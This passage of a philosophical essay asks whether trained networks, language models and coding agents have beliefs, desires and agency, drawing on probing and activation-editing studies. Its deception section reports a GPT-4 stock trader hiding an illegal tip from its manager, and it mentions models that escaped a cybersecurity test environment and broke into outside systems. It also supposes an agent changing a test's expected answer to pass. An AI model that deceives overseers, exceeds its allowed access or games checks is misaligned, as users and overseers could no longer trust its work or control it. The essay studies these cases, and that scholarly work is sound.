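The 2025 analysis focused on one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other separately trained networks. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues applied probes like those of Bush and colleagues to two new Sokoban-playing networks, one with two layers and one with four. The four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. The researchers didn't edit these plans, so their result is evidence that such networks represent plans, but not that the plans cause behaviour.

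Du and Chung's follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), used AI agents as the researchers. It gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban player, but no web access, and asked them whether the player formed plans and how these guided its behaviour. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings. They were better at probing than at interventions, and missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

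This is not a fully independent replication, since Stephen Chung also worked on the original study, which may have been in the training data of the agents' models. But the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings when run in a different research system, so they probably weren't just reproducing memorized findings.

### Edits unlike normal operation

A magnetic pulse to someone's brain can make their hand rise. This doesn't show that the person raised it, or that the state the pulse produced is the one that normally raises their hand. The same worry applies to edited networks. Mini and colleagues chose their value of 5.5 by trying several, and the network's training had not prepared it for such edits. Taufeeque and colleagues also had to search for a suitable strength, because strong edits could make the player move at random and weak ones might do nothing.

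Some of the experiments avoid part of this problem. The network does produce the activations copied from another maze, though perhaps never in that combination. Erasing a channel's memory can show whether the network normally depends on it. Erasure may also do general damage, but erasing the other 37 channels had a much smaller effect, which is evidence against that explanation. The case for causation is strongest in Sokoban, where edits, erasures and the network's wiring all point to the same states.

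Failed edits are also hard to interpret. The probes for the player's direction had mixed useful channels with others that only correlated with them. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the useful channels directly, the best-case success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Edits to language-model agents commonly fail too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), copying in activations from a run with the agent or its goal in a different place never changed the next move in 456 attempts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) warns that such failures don't prove that a state has no causal role.

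### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses an action according to the goal and what has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone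 who knows the agent's whole policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.75 and the agent succeeds at least three quarters as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.25. The error is then at most 0.1 if the agent can manage sequences of 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.05 if it can manage sequences of 201.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice, which ends up on the side it aims for with probability 0.75, must aim right 20 times, starting from the middle each time. We ask it to pursue one of two goals, either landing on the right at most r times or landing there more than r times. An ideal mouse would pick "more than r" when r is 14 or less, and "at most r" when r is 15 or more. We can tell from its behaviour which goal it is pursuing, and from the switch at 15 out of 20 we can infer that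 P is about 0.75.

The result doesn't extend to agents that are good only at single-step goals. To choose well, they need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's policy.

They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

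The theorem supports only part of the first of the five conditions, that a system has belief-like and desire-like states. It shows that the policy contains the information that beliefs about the environment would need. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan. An agent could instead look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. We could work out how slippery the ice is from this table, although no entry mentions ice and the agent only ever looks up one entry at a time. Such a table would be far too big to build for most environments, which is a practical reason, separate from the theorem, to expect real systems to store the information more compactly.

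The theorem also doesn't show that the model causes behaviour. We calculate the model from what the agent would do in many situations, so it summarises the agent's dispositions, much as solubility summarises what sugar does in water. To identify a cause, we would have to find a state inside the agent with the same content, change it, and see whether the agent's choices changed to match. The theorem provides no evidence of desires either, because it takes the agent's goals as given. It doesn't apply to the maze and Sokoban players, which learned one task each and don't take instructions.

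Richens and colleagues worry that intervention experiments may be circular. Researchers conclude that an edited state is part of a world model if the system's behaviour adapts sensibly to the edit, but assuming that it will adapt this way is close to assuming that it already has a world model. The problem is less serious because the experiments can fail. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the player's apparent direction, its next move usually stayed the same.

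## Language models trained with reward

The maze and Sokoban players each learned one task, but a single language model can write a poem, play chess and repair a computer program, although it starts by learning only to predict text. The model is a neural network that takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A surrounding program picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

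Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training of language models into two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in passages from a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and its connections are adjusted after each prediction is compared with the actual token. The pretrained network is good at continuing a text but can't reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the network on examples of good answers, then use people's rankings of answers to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. One common method turns the rankings into a reward.

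Millière and Buckner, citing reports from OpenAI and DeepSeek, add that the most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers can reward a model for this reasoning when its final answer is correct. They can also train it on long tasks, in which the model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes another command. The reward may come only after many such steps.

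### Butlin's verdict on text predictors

Butlin concluded in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent. During pretraining, the next passage stays the same whatever the network predicts, so its outputs have no effects that it could learn to exploit. When someone later uses the model to write at length, each word it produces becomes part of its input. But Butlin argued that a system can't produce one output for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, but Butlin didn't count this as agency because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on their next input.

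Training on long tasks can remove both obstacles. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and it can begin either by running the program's tests or by guessing at a fix. In the text it learned from, programmers ran the tests first 40% of the time, so the pretrained model does so with a probability of 0.4. Developers now give it a reward of 1 whenever the repaired program works. If repairs succeed 70% of the time after running the tests and 30% of the time after guessing, the average reward is

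0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

A common training method makes outputs more likely if they receive more reward than average and less likely if they receive less. Running the tests earns 0.24 more than average and guessing earns 0.16 less, so the model learns to run the tests first. Running the tests doesn't repair anything, so, like going Right in the two-route task, it is rewarded only because of what it makes possible later. Butlin doesn't require the model to store a value for each intermediate step, since he accepts Monte Carlo control, which also assigns credit according to the total reward that follows.

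Butlin's account applies less clearly to a model that learned only from rankings of single answers. If each token is an output, early tokens change later inputs and the reward evaluates the whole sequence. If the whole answer is one output, it has no effect on the next question, and the model resembles the bandit solvers that Butlin excludes. How we divide the outputs doesn't matter in long tasks, because the model's commands change the files and test results it reads next.

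Millière and Buckner think many systems built around language models arguably meet Butlin's standard for agency. They also report that in 2025 Butlin distinguished agency from having desires. To have desires, on this account, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have learned a coherent set of them. Most of these systems get their goals from designers instead. Reward training can therefore make a language model a minimal agent without giving it the desires the standard theory requires.

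### Agents with their desires on file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents already have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file that describes its job, relationships and goals, and a program adds sentences about what the resident observes. A language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

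Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several theories of belief and desire. If desires are dispositions to act, the resident wanted a party, since it was disposed to do what would bring one about given what it had observed. An interpretationist should agree, because little else would make sense of all those conversations together. Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to be internal states that have meaning and causal powers and behave roughly as beliefs and desires do in commonsense psychology. The plain English sentences in the resident's file seem to meet these conditions.

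They also identify theories that may conflict with their view. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an unconscious agent would be at most a borderline believer. Theories that tie desire to pleasure may imply that such an agent has no desires. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles science finds they play in human minds, and a language agent's files may not play those roles.

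Bradley (2025) replied in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*) that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have such states. The architecture seems to be a weak point. If someone slipped Larry a note reading "You desire a shave", the note wouldn't make him want one. The Smallville program does more than present a sentence, because it feeds the resident's goals into the planning. But the language model might still be predicting what a person with those goals would do, without anything in the system wanting a party. Changing the sentence that states the goal would change the plan in either case, so we can't tell from that experiment alone which description is right.

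Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what we ordinarily say about chatbots and argue that ChatGPT and similar models are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, we can reliably tell when someone is answering a question, and we constantly find that language models do so. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so evidence that models answer questions is also evidence that they have these states. A causal theorist can accept that link but object that, if answering is an intentional action, we shouldn't assume a model literally answers before finding out whether suitable states cause its words.

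### Representation without a settled goal

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion than Goldstein's earlier work. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world but think it is an open question whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. Their best example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model also predicted moves equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training.

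Later research suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on rules of thumb. But if it has anything like beliefs, they are about the board, and they affect the moves it predicts. It shows how much a model could represent without wanting anything. It doesn't try to win, because it learned only to predict the next move in a list, whether or not that move was good.

A general store of beliefs is harder to find in a large language model. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. On negations of the statements used to train them, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had probably detected some other feature that the true statements in the training set shared.

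There is some evidence that language models have states that resemble intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, activated features for a rhyming word before writing the line that led to it. Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, also write plans and revise them when tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist could naturally explain this behavior by attributing to the agents beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to follow the plan.

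They also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the goal, and many agents keep no memories after a session. Pretraining, posttraining and instructions all shape what the agent does, and may not give it a single set of priorities. The most serious problem is that a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. If someone's apparent goals changed whenever we rephrased a question, we would hesitate to explain their actions by those goals.

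One reply is that each session produces a separate agent. The agent in a chess session wants to win, and the agent in a poetry session has no interest in chess. This explains differences between sessions, but an agent's goal should still survive harmless rewording within its session. Another reply is that all sessions share a hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. That would explain the instability too, but almost any output might please somebody, so a test would need cases in which pleasing the user and doing the stated task lead to different choices.

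A weaker objection is that a deployed model's connections are frozen. Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless its owner can change it in response to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models can learn from examples and corrections in the text they are reading, without changing their connections. The models lose this information when the session ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

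### What controls a model's next move

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated mazes written out as text. The model's moves became less accurate in larger and more cluttered mazes, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the exit with limited skill. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. Probes recovered a coarse map from the model's activations, showing roughly where the model and the exit were, as well as several planned moves.

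The model also handled goals that were only a means to another goal, succeeding every time it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. The key-collecting game player behaved similarly, but it had learned in a game where keys led to reward. The language model's behaviour alone doesn't show that it wanted the key for its own sake, because it may have mistakenly believed that it needed the key or simply associated keys with mazes.

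*The belief-action gap in language model agents* examined the same model over 3,194 decisions in a maze with a key and a door. Researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its situation, and its past choices to estimate which positions it preferred. They measured how far each move fell short of the best one, given those beliefs and preferences. The average shortfall was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, its position was harder to read from its activations after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its preferences without giving it a clearer representation of the maze.

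The estimated preferences are rough, however. They predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may come from errors in these estimates. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. But the researchers asked for these reports separately, so the information may not have been active when the model chose its move. Editing the model's activations also gave the researchers only limited control over its moves.

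Editing the text a model reads works much better. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models written records of reasons, memories and prohibitions, and had them choose among six actions. One large model chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the decisive information and 3.7% of the time without it. In a later test, another model usually followed a decisive record even when Jia had swapped in one from a different event.

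These experiments show that text in a model's input can control what it does, but Jia draws no conclusion about agency from them. In some tests the decisive record contained a code for the correct action, so the model only had to read the code and follow it. The results are more relevant to the causal theory if we count the text as part of the agent, because the written records could then be among its internal states.

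### Written reasoning as a cause

If the text can contain an agent's reasons, the obvious place to look is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The increase was almost the same when the researchers included only points before the model had stated its decision in the text.

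The researchers also took reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another. The model's forced choice followed the inserted reasoning, which is good evidence that written reasoning can cause a choice. However, the model might just have copied a decision already stated in the text, so inserting only premises would be even more informative. Researchers could change "there is a wall on the left" to "there is a wall on the right", remove any statement of the conclusion, and see whether the model turned the other way.

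Some of the reasoning seems not to affect the choice. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The later reasoning may therefore only accompany a choice that the earlier reasoning helped produce. It could still help keep that choice in place. Researchers could test this by altering the later text.

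Even when the text affects a choice, it may not do so through its meaning to us. Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. In such cases, writing may help by giving the network more steps to compute, as circling gave the Sokoban player time to plan. Written reasoning expresses the model's reasons only if its content affects the choice. The transplants suggest that it does in the maze task, but they don't show that it does in every task.

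A model's explanations after it has acted are weaker evidence. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two models to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, so the network was in the same state each time. When Shkolnikov later asked for the number, the answers varied, so the models had not chosen a particular number before the question. Once a number was in the text, the models kept to it and gave explanations that fitted it. They could also recall a real reason if Shkolnikov had supplied one in advance.

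People can be wrong about their reasons too, as the woman who poisoned Charles may be, so we can't learn the cause of a choice from the explanation alone. She may still have had a reason even if she is wrong about what it was, and something like a reason may still have caused a model's choice even if the model made up its explanation.

### Deception and borrowed objectives

The same distinction matters when a model misleads someone. In an earlier experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader, and it traded on an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov varied the story for two newer models and measured, before any words were randomly chosen, how likely each model was to conceal the tip.

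Both models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for one and 13 for the other. The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question, and nearly vanished for one model under some phrasings. Still, it suggests that the chance to mislead the manager was one of the causes.

The trader's stated objective explains less. Telling the models that the trader wanted to maximise returns made them more likely to hide the tip when hiding it protected the profits, but also somewhat more likely to hide it when hiding it would lose the profits. Someone who wanted money and understood the situation should have become less likely to hide the tip in the second case. The objective may therefore not have been the reason for concealment in the first case, even though it made concealment look reasonable. Shkolnikov treats this comparison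 as exploratory because the models may not have reliably understood the payoffs. If they didn't, a real desire for profit combined with a false belief could have produced the same result.

Davidson distinguishes a reason that fits an action from the reason that causes it. Shkolnikov uses this distinction to conclude that a model is an agent only if an objective of its own drives its behaviour, and that no existing deception experiment shows that one does. In each experiment Shkolnikov reviews, the objective could have come from the prompt, the training or the program around the model.

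This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire to deceive from a story about a stock trader. But Davidson's distinction concerns which reason caused an action, while Shkolnikov also asks where that reason came from. An objective that came from outside the model can still be the model's own, like the love of music in the daughter whose parents brought her up to have it. That depends on whether the model has taken the objective on in a way that guides what it does.

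### Network, character or program

It isn't obvious which thing would have taken it on. The trained network is one candidate, but a single network can serve many sessions at once, helping one person to attack a proposal and another to defend it. Its connections contain general abilities and tendencies, but no record that a particular user's program failed a test this morning. All its sessions together, treated as one agent, also lack the unity of purpose that Shea requires.

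Another candidate is the character that the model plays, such as the stock trader. We can often predict a model's words by asking what the character would say, so an interpretationist may be content to credit the character with beliefs and desires. The causal theory also requires those beliefs and desires to cause the behavior. When an actor playing Hamlet stabs Polonius through the curtain, Hamlet's beliefs and desires make sense of the thrust, but the actor's own beliefs and desires cause it. Similarly, a character's desires would cause the model's words only if something in the system played the role of those desires.

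Shkolnikov tried to separate the model from its character by telling it that the trader's money was fictional and that its own performance would receive a separate score. Both the money and the score affected its answers, the score more strongly. This doesn't fully separate the two, because "your own score" is also a phrase in the prompt, and the model could be playing a second character, an AI system that cares about its score.

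The program surrounding the network is a third candidate. It can store the goal, call the network repeatedly, run the network's commands and reject work that fails a check. Shkolnikov describes an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into outside systems. The prompt had supplied their objective, and the program kept the task going. If a model stops pursuing an objective once the program is removed, Shkolnikov attributes the persistence to the program rather than the model.

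That seems right about persistence, but a program that only sends the instruction "continue" doesn't decide what to do next. The best candidate for the agent may be the session, meaning the network as it processes a particular text, together with the tools and memory it is using. The session contains the goal, the information and the process that combines them. This view is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session is a separate agent.

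### A coding agent and the five conditions

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that miscounts days. The agent plans to rewrite the part that reads dates. It runs a test, and the program counts 28 days from 1 February to 1 March 2024 instead of 29. The agent writes that the problem must be leap years, drops its plan, corrects the leap-year rule and runs the test again.

The agent could use the information about the test to repair the program, write a bug report or warn the user, so the information isn't tied to one response as the plover's is. This makes it a good candidate for a belief on Starzak and Newen's account. The agent also seems to have something like an intention, since its plan guided what it did until the test gave it a reason to reconsider.

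Whether the agent has a desire depends more on the theory. If a desire is a disposition to act, the agent wants something, because it will try another route when the first one fails. An engineer could find out whether it wants an accurate calendar or just a passed test by letting it edit the test. If it changed the expected answer from 29 to 28, it probably only wanted to pass. On the reward theory, it has no desire while its connections are frozen, just as Tesber would have none with its learning switched off.

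**Rationalising the behaviour.** If the agent wants an accurate calendar and believes that the leap-year rule is wrong, correcting the rule makes sense from its point of view. Running the test also makes sense, even though a test doesn't fix anything. The agent easily meets this condition if it meets the first.

To check whether the test result caused the agent's action, an engineer could restore the session to the moment before the agent read the result and insert a different failure, such as a wrong count across New Year. If the agent then corrected the rule for the end of the year, the test result was a cause. The engineer could also change the request to "find the fault but change nothing" and see whether the agent stopped at a diagnosis. Jia's results make it likely that many agents would respond to such changes. A realist who wants to find the desire inside the network has less evidence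 to draw on. Edits to Othello-GPT's activations changed its predictions, but the edited states represented the board and not a goal. Edits to the maze model's activations gave only limited control over its moves.

The agent passes Peacocke and Bishop's test for causing an action in the right way if different failures lead it to make correspondingly different repairs. But the random choice of tokens creates a new kind of accident. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to rewriting the date reader and 0.1 to correcting the leap-year rule, and the program happens to pick the second. The repair fits the agent's goal and works, but it was picked by luck. This differs somewhat from the climber's case, because his thoughts had no control over how his fingers moved. If reading the test result raised the probability of the right repair from almost nothing to 0.1, the agent's information had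 some control over the outcome, though much less than at 0.9.

**Belonging to the system.** The user's wish started the task, but the user may know nothing about leap years and may be away while the agent works, so the agent isn't like a remote-controlled robot. Its goal may disappear when the session ends, but a desire can be brief, and Ludwig's five-minute-old person would still act for reasons. If we treat the session as the system, the goal, the test result and the plan are all part of it.

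The remaining doubt is that the network may only be imitating a careful programmer, and that this programmer's desire for an accurate calendar would be as fictional as Hamlet's desire for revenge. That doubt is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. In the earlier example, such a model ran the tests first 40% of the time because programmers did. Imitation doesn't explain why training with reward made it run them more often than the programmers had, which happened because running them led to working programs.
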